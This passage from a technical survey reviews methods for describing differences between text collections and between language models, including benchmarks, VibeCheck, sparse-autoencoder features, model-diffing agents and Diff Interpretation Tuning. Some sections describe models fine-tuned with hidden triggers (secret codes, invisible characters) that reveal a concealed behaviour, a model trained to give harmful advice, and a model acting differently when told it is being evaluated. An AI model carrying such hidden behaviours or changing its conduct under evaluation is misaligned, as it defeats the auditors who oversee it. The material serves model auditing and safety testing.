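### Testing sixty candidates at once

A threshold of 0.05 means that a useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing. That may be acceptable for one candidate, but the system tests 60. If all 60 are useless, about 60 × 0.05 = 3 will pass, and if the tests are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. At a threshold of 0.001, the expected number falls to 60 × 0.001 = 0.06, or about one false finding for every 17 sets of 60 useless candidates.

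Zhong and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.001. This is close to the Bonferroni correction for 60 candidates, which divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests to give about 0.0008.

The system looks first for descriptions of A and then for descriptions of B, so it can test 120 candidates per comparison, or 81,000 across OpenD5. If all of them were useless, about 81 would still pass by chance. By this calculation, chance could explain only a small part of the 3,296 descriptions the system returned. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the verifier judges each text correctly and that the candidates didn't come from the texts used to test them.

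Later systems vary in how strict they are. Jiang and colleagues accept any difference above one percentage point. If a property occurs in 30% of the documents on both sides and the user has 1,000 documents from each, chance alone will produce a gap of more than one point in the expected direction about 31% of the time. About 19 of 60 useless candidates would therefore pass.

Sengupta and colleagues, whose system revises a hypothesis after each test, divide the threshold by the number of revisions. This stops the system from rewording a hypothesis until it passes by luck. The correction doesn't account for how many different hypotheses the system starts from, so a long search could still accumulate false findings. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally that anyone who generates many hypotheses should use statistical tests designed for testing many at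 once.

### Why the texts have to be new

The proposer reads only a small sample, so testing its candidate descriptions on thousands of other texts catches most accidental patterns. Testing them on texts the proposer could never have read is safer still, because a description will fit the texts it was based on even if it fits no others.

For example, suppose a predicate is true of 20% of the texts on both sides. By chance, it is true of 10 of the 25 texts that the proposer reads from A, but only 2 of the 25 from B. If each side has 50 texts in total, the 25 unread texts on each side will contain about 5 more matches. The totals are then 15 out of 50 and 7 out of 50, which gives a validity of 0.16 when the true value is zero. With 1,000 texts on each side, the same accident adds only 0.008.

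Choosing the highest-scoring candidates creates a second problem, which a large collection doesn't solve. The top candidate out of 60 is likely to have scored too high by chance on the texts used to rank it. The people running the system can make this worse by adjusting the prompt after seeing which descriptions pass.

This is why Zhong and colleagues split every OpenD5 collection in half. The system proposes and tests candidates on the exploration half, and people check the results on the held-out validation half. Because the researchers fine-tuned the verifier on human ratings of some of the same comparisons, they trained three versions, each on two thirds of the comparisons, and always used the version that had not seen the comparison being tested.

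A random split can't catch everything, because both halves come from the same source. If forty passengers reviewed the same delayed flight, about twenty of the reviews will land in each half, and a description of that one delay could pass both tests. The same thing happens with chatbots if answers to one prompt land in both halves. A test on texts from another source is harder to pass, and Liu and colleagues run one for all seven real tasks in HypoBench.

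### Twenty-one discoveries checked by people

Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 to have people check 21 descriptions. At that rate, checking all 3,296 would have cost about $235,000.

For each text, three crowdworkers chose among "certainly yes" (worth 1), "likely yes" (0.75), "neutral" (0.5), "likely no" (0.25) and "certainly no" (0). They could also answer "confusing", which counted as two scores of 0.5, so it pulled the average towards the middle more than "neutral" did. Answers of "certainly yes", "likely yes" and "confusing" gave a score of (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.69. Workers were instructed not to give credit for something merely similar. For example, "Really love the flight!!" does not mention a good breakfast on the plane, even if a happy passenger probably had one.

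Thirteen of the 21 descriptions survived. To account for the number of tests, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limited the expected share of false findings among those kept to 10%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th of *m* with (*k*/*m*) × 0.10, and keeps every finding up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit.

The paper gives the resulting cut-off as 7%, which looks slightly too high. The limit for the thirteenth of 21 p-values is (13/21) × 0.10 = 0.062, but the largest p-value among the thirteen findings is 0.070. It belongs to the finding that ABC news headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014, which has a validity of only 0.03. The other twelve findings are well within the limit.

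The 62% pass rate (13 of 21) is probably higher than a random sample of descriptions would have achieved, because the researchers picked the 21 by hand. They chose relevant descriptions that crowdworkers could judge without expert knowledge and that seemed likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts. A sample that small can also miss a real difference, so the eight descriptions that failed may still be true. The verifier's own score is the only evidence that the other 3,275 descriptions are valid.

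### How well the verifier agreed with people

Each of the thirteen surviving descriptions has two validity scores, one from the verifier and one from the crowdworkers. These are seven of them:

| Description | More often true of | Verifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "argues for a path forward to promote the fair and just treatment of immigrants" | Obama's speeches on immigrants than Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
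| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | Trump's speeches than Obama's | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| "mentions lack of legroom" | reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline than of Air Canada | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| "mentions children or family" | women's happy moments than men's | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | headlines from 2020 than from 2019 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| "contains keywords related to business, finance or trading" | tweets by bots than by people | 0.35 | 0.08 |
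| "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling" | one cluster of poems than the rest | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The verifier's score is higher for all thirteen, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. The ratio between the two scores ranges from about 1.3 for the coronavirus headlines to 5 for the poems, so dividing every verifier score by a fixed number wouldn't correct the difference.

The verifier was better at ranking the descriptions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. With only thirteen descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The figure also leaves out the eight descriptions that failed, which may be the ones the verifier misjudged most. A user can reasonably use the verifier's ranking to decide which descriptions to read first, but should not quote its scores as the size of a difference.

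The verifier's mistakes may explain only part of the gap between the two scores. The verifier read the exploration half and people read the validation half, so some of the gap may come from reusing the proposer's texts, though this effect should be small in large collections. The researchers also favoured descriptions that were likely to reach significance quickly, which probably selected some whose verifier scores were high by luck.

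The crowdworkers' scale may also account for part of the gap. If they had answered "likely yes" for every text in A and "likely no" for every text in B, they would have told the groups apart perfectly, but the validity would have been only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Having the verifier and the crowdworkers score the same texts would show how much of the gap is real disagreement between them.

### HypoBench and newer tests with known answers

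SynD5 plants one wanted difference in each comparison. HypoBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that the previous section introduced, can plant many, and can make them harder to find in several ways. It has 194 datasets, covering five synthetic tasks and seven real ones. On the synthetic tasks, the researchers score how much of the planted rule a method recovers:

discovery rate = share of the true features found × average correctness of the relationships stated for them.

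If a rule involves four features and a method finds three, the first factor is 0.75. If it describes two of the three relationships correctly and gets the third half right, the second factor is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. The discovery rate is their product, about 0.63. It does not penalize false hypotheses, so a method can raise its score by guessing more.

The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 93.8% on the easiest version, which had one feature and clean data. Its score fell to 38.3% when the researchers added features that had no bearing on the outcome, and to 40.0% when they flipped some of the outcomes at random. GPT-4o-mini started lower, at 75.0%, and fell to similar scores. Real collections are full of irrelevant features and noisy labels, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how the models would do in practice.

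Without seeing any data, all four models recovered more than half of the planted rules in the easiest versions of the college admission and shoe sales tasks, but less than 20% on the voting and personality tasks. A high discovery rate on a familiar subject may therefore come from the model's prior knowledge.

On the real tasks, where a model uses the hypotheses to classify new texts, accuracy depends heavily on which model does the classifying. Hypotheses written by Qwen, an open model, gave 78.0% accuracy when Qwen applied them and 64.7% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini reached 61.8% with no hypotheses. A description that works only for the model that wrote it may be too vague for anyone else to use, and testing with a second model is an easy way to check for this. A newer method by Sengupta and colleagues beat earlier ones by 7 to 17 percentage points on average over ten tasks, including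 HypoBench's real ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used planted answers to test the sparse autoencoder method that Xu and colleagues built on. They labelled Wikipedia articles and US bills by whether each belonged to any of five topics, then measured how well different methods recovered the topics. On a scale where 1 means the same topic and 0.5 a related one, their method scored 0.70 on the articles and 0.78 on the bills. HypoGeniC, which prompts a model with labelled examples and refines its hypotheses on the ones it gets wrong, scored 0.20 and 0.30. A simple topic model scored 0.88 on the bills, higher than either method.

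Movva and colleagues also ran a strict held-out test on three real datasets, which paired headlines with clicks, restaurant reviews with ratings, and speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. Each method supplied 20 hypotheses per dataset, and they put all 20 into one regression with a significance threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A hypothesis counted only if it improved the prediction beyond what the other 19 achieved. This addresses a weakness that Zhong and colleagues had noted in their 2023 system, which could count the same complaint about rude staff twice if the wording differed slightly. The autoencoder method had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the three other methods each had between 20 and 24.

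*HypoForge* reports the reverse order, using a test that counts a hit when a method produces a hypothesis that people had already written for the same research problem. HypoForge's own system had a hit rate of 0.648, HypoGeniC 0.472, and the autoencoder method 0.208. A method that finds real but unexpected patterns will do well on a significance test and badly on this one. Neither ranking shows which method is better for a user with a particular question, who needs a description that is both relevant and true.

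The newest benchmark, from *Searching for What Matters* (October 2026), gives the system no question. Researchers from Virginia Tech and Amazon planted 351 rules in 15 tables of one to ten million rows. A system receives a table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and has to find as many of the rules as it can. The data are columns of numbers and categories, so unlike in HypoBench, the system doesn't have to work out what to look for in a text.

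Because the researchers wrote the simulation behind each table, they can test any claim by changing a variable and running the simulation again. A system gets credit for a true claim even if it isn't one of the planted rules, and loses credit for a false one. If a claim states the size of an effect, that size has to be within 10% of the true one. For example, if customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave, a claim of seven points is wrong.

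The best system was right in 47% of its claims and found 51% of the planted rules, for an F1 score of 0.49, against 0.35 for the strongest alternative. After each discovery, the system removes the part of the outcome that the discovery explains, so that one strong pattern doesn't hide weaker ones. In most of its failures, it found a relevant variable but got the conditions or the form of the relationship wrong.

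## Comparing two language models by what they write

Most of the collections described so far existed before anyone compared them. A researcher comparing two language models can instead choose what they write about and collect as many answers as the budget allows. Anyone who can send prompts to both models can do this, including customers and outside safety testers. This work is usually called model diffing, and it aims to find changes that nobody thought to test for, which an ordinary benchmark would miss.

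### From paired answers to descriptions

Kempf and colleagues use a simple version of the procedure that relies entirely on prompting:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reads the two answers to each prompt and notes how they differ. One note might be "Model A is more verbose".
3. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups notes that have similar embeddings.
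4. Gemini reads each group of notes and writes one description for it, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. The program assigns the description to whichever model most of the notes named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of the notes, the program discards the group.
6. An LLM judge tests the remaining descriptions on the original prompts, and then on 500 new ones.

Hiding the model names keeps "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" in the same group. If the names were visible, the two descriptions could form separate groups, and each would look like a consistent difference even though neither model is consistently more verbose.

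The 65% rule is a weak filter for small groups. If the two models were equally verbose, a group of ten notes would split at least seven to three about a third of the time. With 100 notes, a split of at least 65 to 35 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Descriptions from small groups therefore depend heavily on the judge's later checks.

The judge receives the prompt, the description and the two answers in random order. It picks the answer that fits the description better, or neither. It isn't told which model the description should fit, so it can't just confirm the expected result.

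### VibeCheck and what users prefer

VibeCheck, the earlier system by Dunlap and colleagues, describes each difference as an axis with two ends, such as "formal" and "friendly". The judges decide which of two answers is closer to the friendly end. The score is 1 if it is model A's answer, −1 if it is model B's, and 0 if the two are equally close or the axis doesn't apply.

The researchers set three criteria for a useful axis. First, it should be well defined, so that different judges agree about it. The researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and discard any axis below 0.2. Second, it should differentiate the models, so its average score over all the pairs, called the separability score, must be at least 0.05 away from zero. Third, it should be user-aligned, meaning that it helps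 predict which answer people prefer.

VibeCheck doesn't filter on the last criterion. The researchers assumed that a proposer told to look for useful differences would find ones that matter to users, and they measured afterwards how those differences related to preference.

The proposer, GPT-4o, first reads 20 pairs of answers, five at a time, and suggests axes on which they differ. After the judges score the answers on these axes, a simple classifier uses the scores to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then reads pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for axes not yet on the list, so that it doesn't keep finding the same obvious differences.

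VibeCheck's main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. In 2024, Llama 3 70B was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, even though it did worse on standard tests of knowledge. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting, gave more examples and said less about ethics. Voters tended to favour all of these traits, which may explain some of Llama's popularity.

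The axes identified which model wrote which answer 80% of the time and predicted the voter's choice 61% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. A generic list of ten common differences between chatbots, written by GPT-4o, identified the model 72% of the time and predicted the voter's choice 61% of the time. The discovered axes were therefore better than the generic list for telling the models apart, but no better for predicting what people liked.

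Results on other tasks were similar. These tasks had no human votes, so GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the preferences. On maths problems, the two judges favoured GPT-4o's answers over Llama's 76% of the time, and the axes predicted their choice 73% of the time. On news summaries, they favoured one model 71% of the time, and the axes were right 61% of the time. In both cases, always predicting the favoured model would have been more accurate. VibeCheck therefore provides much better evidence of how two models differ than of why people prefer one of them.

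The VibeCheck paper also compares the system's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. The system found most of the differences that people had noticed, such as ChatGPT's more formal tone. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts and that it sticks more closely to the question. A proposer can detect a formal tone from the text alone, but it needs factual knowledge to detect an invented fact. VibeCheck's axes can also change from one run to the next.

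### Counting features with a reader model

A model prompted to propose differences can miss some. Jiang and colleagues instead start from a fixed set of tens of thousands of possible differences and count how often each one occurs.

The researchers pass every answer through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be one of the models being compared. A sparse autoencoder splits the reader's internal activity into 65,536 features. A language model labeled each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. A feature counts as present if it becomes active anywhere in the answer. They then treat each feature as a predicate and compute its validity.

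The autoencoder's existing feature labels are often poor, so a language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences. It then condenses them into at most ten descriptions, and an LLM judge checks these against the answers. The autoencoder only finds the candidate differences, and prompted models still write and check the descriptions.

In one comparison, ten leading models of 2025 answered 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of the other nine. For example, one riddle described eggs going in and out of a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket and answered several possible versions of the question.

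The same method can track changes across a series of models. Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, each generation mentioned trade-offs more often than the last. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also began to offer follow-ups tailored to the conversation. The method can also compare the same model under different conditions. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, the share of its answers to coding problems that showed structured thinking rose by 19 percentage points.

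Using only prompted models to compare answers cost two to eight times as much as using the reader. The saving is greatest when comparing many models, because the reader processes each answer only once, while a prompted proposer must reread the answers for every new comparison.

Jiang and colleagues' method is closely related to HypotheSAEs, the method by Movva and colleagues from the previous section. The autoencoder in HypotheSAEs works on embeddings of whole texts, while Jiang and colleagues use the reader's activity on each token, which can capture small details of wording and punctuation.

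A fixed set of features also has gaps. The researchers found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and think this may be because Goodfire, which released the autoencoder, had removed many harmful ones. That is a serious drawback for safety testers, who may be looking for exactly those features. Labels can also be misleading. When the researchers asked a model to write in a more organised tone, one of the top features was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

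### Where one model predicts better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict existing text. It uses about 80 million words from websites, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. For each word, it records an embedding of the word in context and the probability each model gave it. This requires access to the models' probabilities, not just their answers.

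They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these records, so that a feature could represent a type of context in which one model did better. Each record contained 768 embedding values but only two probabilities, which could easily have had little effect on the features. To prevent this, they scaled up the probabilities to make up 70% of the record's total magnitude. For each feature with a clear gap between the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read up to 50 of the words that activated it most and described what they had in common.

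The descriptions are very specific, such as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. In a comparison of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of two sizes, the larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and dialect.

An average over all the text would hide many of these differences. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was much worse than the original at predicting text overall, but it was better in 17 of the 26 contexts that BehaviorBox found. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost identical averages, yet comparing them produced the most features.

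Predicting other people's text differs from writing, so the researchers also checked what the larger Llama and OLMo models wrote on their own. In 500 texts from each model, they counted eight words and symbols that BehaviorBox had linked to one model or the other. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the expected model's texts. Another, the "morrow" in the old spelling "to-morrow", didn't appear in the sample, but in a larger set of 5,000 texts, Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did.

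### Frequency, accuracy and the trouble with combining them

When a judge tests a description on *n* prompts, it can pick the right model, the wrong model or neither. If it picks the right model *r* times and the wrong one *w* times, Kempf and colleagues define

frequency = (*r* + *w*)/*n*, and accuracy = *r*/(*r* + *w*).

Frequency is how often the described behaviour appears. Accuracy is how often the description identifies the right model when the behaviour does appear. Together they give the single score described in the first section:

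(*r* − *w*)/*n* = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A trait that appears on 5% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.05, the same as one that appears on every prompt and points to the right model 52.5% of the time.

On 500 test prompts, the rare trait would be right 25 times out of 25. A coin toss would match that about once in 33 million attempts, so the trait is almost certainly a real difference between the models. The common trait would be right about 262 times out of 500. A coin toss would do at least that well about 15% of the time, so this trait may not be a real difference.

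VibeCheck's separability score has the same form, so its threshold can discard rare but important findings. Its threshold of 0.05 would have removed the first section's description of dangerous advice, which scored 0.034.

That description's 100% accuracy also needs some caution, because it is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%). The true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 80%. That is still strong evidence of a difference, but a safety tester who found it would want to try many more prompts that could elicit harmful advice.

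### The head-to-head test

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues ran the prompting method and a version of the autoencoder method on three pairs of models. In the first pair, a small Qwen model had learned to give risky financial advice. In the second, a Gemma model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. The third pair was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview, and nobody knew in advance how they differed.

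Showing the reader the prompt as well as the answer improved the autoencoder method. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Besides frequency and accuracy, the measures are acceptance rate, interestingness and abstraction level. The acceptance rate is the share of descriptions that the judge confirms on the prompts that produced them. Interestingness and abstraction level are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models. Abstraction is low for a description of a single punctuation mark and high for one about how a model reasons. Neither extreme is ideal, since a user learns little from "uses '|' more often", and "produces better responses" is too vague to act on.

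The two methods had similar frequency, accuracy and interestingness overall. The main difference was in abstraction, where the prompting method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 on the three pairs and the autoencoder method between 2.4 and 3.5. The prompting method usually had a higher acceptance rate too. These are some of the descriptions, a few of them shortened:

| Model | Method | Description | Frequency | Accuracy | Abstraction |
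|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Prompting | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Autoencoder | gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident solution | 17.2% | 96.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Prompting | makes up facts and details | 39.1% | 71.3% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Autoencoder | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 9.0% | 91.1% | 3.3 |
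| Gemini preview | Prompting | uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview | Autoencoder | uses more of the "\|" and "-" characters that make up tables | 9.2% | 95.7% | 1.3 |

The first two rows show how much a description's frequency depends on its wording. Both descriptions are about bad advice, but the broader one applied to five times as many prompts and was almost as accurate. The 3.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the fine-tuning affected the model's advice.

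The second and third rows are a real example of the problem with combined scores. Overconfident advice scores 0.16 and made-up facts score 0.17, although overconfident advice is a far more reliable sign of the fine-tuned model.

Both methods were less accurate on the Gemini pair, where the differences were probably subtler. The prompting method averaged 63.4% there and the autoencoder method 72.3%, while both were above 87% on the other two pairs. Only the prompting method revealed that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave much shorter answers, which is easy to confirm by counting tokens. Most findings from either method were fairly dull, with average ratings for interestingness between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

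These results are less favourable to autoencoders than those of Jiang and colleagues, whose method found bigger differences than prompting did. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues measured success with a score that combined frequency and accuracy. Kempf and colleagues also used a stronger prompting method and allowed the autoencoder method 40 descriptions instead of ten.

*So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a doctoral thesis that brings together VisDiff, VibeCheck and the autoencoder work, presents autoencoder features as a cheap, general tool for such comparisons. The head-to-head test doesn't contradict the claim about cost, but it suggests that the descriptions are not generally better. For a single pair of models, it makes sense to start with prompting and add an autoencoder if small details of wording or formatting matter.

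Comparing individual tokens didn't help find more abstract differences. Kempf and colleagues also found the points in an answer where the two Gemini versions' predictions for the next token differed most, and had each version continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading used hash signs or bold type.

### The assumption that neither method found

Both methods revealed that the fine-tuned Gemma model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but neither method revealed the intended behaviour, which was to assume that the user was a woman.

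The training had worked, because the model showed the assumption when the researchers asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" The problem was the test prompts. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 as likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender.

Kempf and colleagues then collected 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. At that rate, each model would give at most about four such answers to the 57 prompts in the original comparison. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts found no difference either.

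The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. Better judging wouldn't have made the comparison work, though, because there was so little to find in the answers.

### How the choice of prompts limits the findings

Some traits appear whatever the prompt is about. Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, then compared it with the same model without the instructions. They looked for each persona using only prompts about the other 35. The method identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the unrelated topics revealed it.

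Narrower changes may not show up on every set of prompts. The same researchers tested a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 candidate descriptions passed the statistical test. On BOLD, a set of prompts that ask a model to continue texts about people and other subjects, an average of ten out of 50 passed. The altered model more often left blanks or gave vague or wrong information, though the effect was mild.

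The form of the answer also affects which differences show up. Pope and colleagues also examined a Llama 3 model after an editing method had changed ten facts in its weights. The edited model seemed almost unchanged when it could only answer yes or no to the personality prompts, but when it could write freely, it often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edit probably affected much more than the fact it targeted.

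A tester who suspects a particular behaviour can write prompts to bring it out. Without such a suspicion, the tester can search for inputs on which the models disagree. Malladi, Menon and colleagues, in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, generate such inputs by optimisation, then have a language model explain the pattern. The tester can also change how the models produce their answers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies the differences between two models' predictions for each token, which can expose words that the fine-tuned model would almost never produce in ordinary use. Both approaches need access to more than the models' finished answers.

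### Agents that write their own prompts

An agent can also choose new prompts based on the models' earlier answers. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* described one that has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each of two models. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it finds strong evidence that they differ, and to report no difference if the evidence doesn't hold up.

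The laboratory used the agent on several versions of Gemini, running it 50 times on each pair with a different starting prompt each time. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused a request about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero "Elias Thorne" in stories about brave people of various professions. A general set of prompts would probably contain too few requests about weapons or brave people to reveal either pattern.

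To test the agent on known differences, the researchers gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as answering in French if the prompt was under 30 words. In one run, the agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts of less than about 175 characters, which is nearly the same rule. The agent was generally better at identifying what the difference was than at identifying when it occurred.

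Comparing two models also worked better than examining one alone. In one test, the altered model indented its Python code by a different number of spaces whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent that compared the two models noticed the different indentation, but not the connection with animals. An agent that could see only the altered model reported that the model named all the dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby".

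The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. But it proposes and tests each description in the same conversation, so it has no held-out data. The researchers expect that having a second agent do the testing would substantially reduce false findings. Their results on Gemini are based on spot checks, so they are weaker evidence than descriptions tested on hundreds of new prompts.

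Google DeepMind also tried the agent on the Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. The agent could have asked about wedding clothes, but like the earlier methods, it missed the assumption and reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuned model, arguing that its side effects are more noticeable than the behaviour it was trained to show. That is a fair defence of the agent's findings, which seem to be true, but a real model with a hidden behaviour could also have obvious side effects.

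The agent probably failed partly because it was instructed to finish once it had confirmed one difference. When a model gives short, plain answers to almost everything, the agent can confirm that difference within a few prompts. VibeCheck avoids some repetition by asking for differences that are not yet on its list, and the agent could do the same by starting each run with the findings of earlier ones.

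## Training a model to describe how fine-tuning changed it

An agent that chooses its own prompts can still miss a change that appears only under a condition it doesn't think to try. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built models that each had a favourite topic, such as basketball, and brought it into their answers only when the user's message began with a particular code. An agent running on GPT-5.1 usually failed to find the topic when it could ask the altered model and the original up to 20 questions. Raising the limit to 100 for one model barely helped. The agent did well once the researchers told it the code, so its problem was finding the condition.

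Fine-tuning also leaves traces that don't depend on finding the right prompt. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight diff, which contains the whole change. Running both models on the same text also lets us compare their activations (the numbers each model computes on the way to an answer) and the scores they give to every possible next token. These are all numbers, and a weight diff can contain billions of them, so a person can't just read it.

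### Making thousands of models with known answers

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). Like the 2022 recipe for training a proposer, it starts from descriptions and produces examples to fit them, but each example is an entire fine-tuned model. For the hidden topics, the procedure was:

1. Pick a topic and a code. GPT-4o-mini answers 270 general questions in the style of a fan of that topic.
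2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model to give those answers when the code is present, and to respond as the original would when the code is wrong or missing.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics. The correct answer to "What topic were you trained on?" is now known for every model.
4. Train one small add-on that makes each of these models answer that question correctly when attached to it.
5. Attach the add-on to a model it has never seen and ask the same question.

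The add-on is a low-rank adapter. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids, and the adapter changes each grid by adding the product of two much thinner ones. Changing every number in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid would require learning about 16.8 million values. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, learns one column and one row of 4,096 values each and multiplies them to fill the grid. Goel and colleagues used rank-1 adapters to create the hidden-topic models and a rank-16 adapter to describe them.

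Training adjusts the describing adapter to make the correct answers as probable as possible, averaged over all the models. If *A* is the adapter, *M*ᵢ is the *i*th of *n* fine-tuned models, *q*ᵢ is the question and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, the loss to minimise is

*L*(*A*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₜ log *P*(*y*ᵢ,ₜ | *q*ᵢ, earlier tokens of *y*ᵢ; model *M*ᵢ + *A*),

where *y*ᵢ,ₜ is the *t*th token of the answer. Only *A* changes during this training. The adapter and the question are the same for every model, so only the model's own weights can determine which topic it should name.

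The adapter and the weight diff are both added to the original weights, so the order of adding them doesn't matter. The original model with the adapter attached can therefore also be seen as an interpreter, which receives a weight diff as input by having it added to its weights. This way, the diff's billions of numbers don't have to fit into a prompt. But the adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe, and the interpreter has no access to the unaltered original for comparison.

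A hidden-topic model based on Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, took about 29 seconds to train on one high-end graphics processor and cost 1.6 cents. At that price, all 4,660 training models would cost about $75, plus the cost of generating the text.

### Tests on models it had never seen

For DIT, held-out data means new models, each with a topic or headline that no training model had, rather than the new texts or prompts of earlier sections. A test on 100 held-out models gives 100 independent results, and asking each model more questions wouldn't increase that number.

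The first test used 4,660 models with hidden topics for training and 100 for testing. The second used models that had each learned about a news event. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 stories that spread the headline's content over many sentences, so that no sentence resembled the headline. The researchers fine-tuned one model on each set of stories, trained a new adapter on 8,760 of these models, and tested whether the adapter could recover the headlines of the other 100.

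An LLM judge compared each answer with the truth on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The question-asking baselines passed the altered model's replies to another language model, o4-mini, which guessed the topic or headline. These are the average scores for two of the models:

| Method | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
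| One direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| 20 questions, with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Asking for a news story and summarising it | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| DIT, adapter from the other test | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

On hidden topics, DIT did about as well without the code as 20 questions did with it. On Qwen3-4B, 94 of the 100 answers scored 4 or 5. Across the five models tested, DIT's lowest average score was 4.14, on the smallest model. DIT also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, a kind of condition absent from the adapter's training.

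DIT's advantage was smaller on news because what those models had learned wasn't hidden. Asking for a short news story with the same prompt used in fine-tuning produced one about the right event. DIT still scored higher, partly because the stories contained extra details that sometimes ended up in the summaries.

The judge's scores are fairly generous. One headline was about officials who took money from library renovation and spent it on road repairs. The adapter answered that officials had delayed road repairs after a budget change, which is nearly the opposite, but the answer scored 3. An answer with that score can be good enough for a user who wants the general subject, but not for one who wants to know what the model learned from fine-tuning.

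Many of the held-out topics also probably resembled training topics. Both sets were drawn at random from the same list of 7,930 topics, which a language model had generated from 100 categories. The test set alone includes "Quantum Mechanics", "Quantum Simulation" and "Quantum Themed Literature". The results show that DIT can name new topics similar to those it was trained on.

### Where the adapter failed

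The last row of the table shows the results of swapping the adapters. Neither the adapter trained on hidden topics nor the one trained on news could describe the kind of change the other was trained on. Scores were between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as for simply asking the model. An outside tester usually doesn't know what kind of change to expect, so they would have no way to choose the right adapter.

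More models of the same kind would probably not have fixed this. On Qwen3-4B, the score for hidden topics rose from 3.24 with 72 training models to 4.73 with 1,165, but only to 4.78 with all 4,660. Goel and colleagues blame the lack of variety in their training data.

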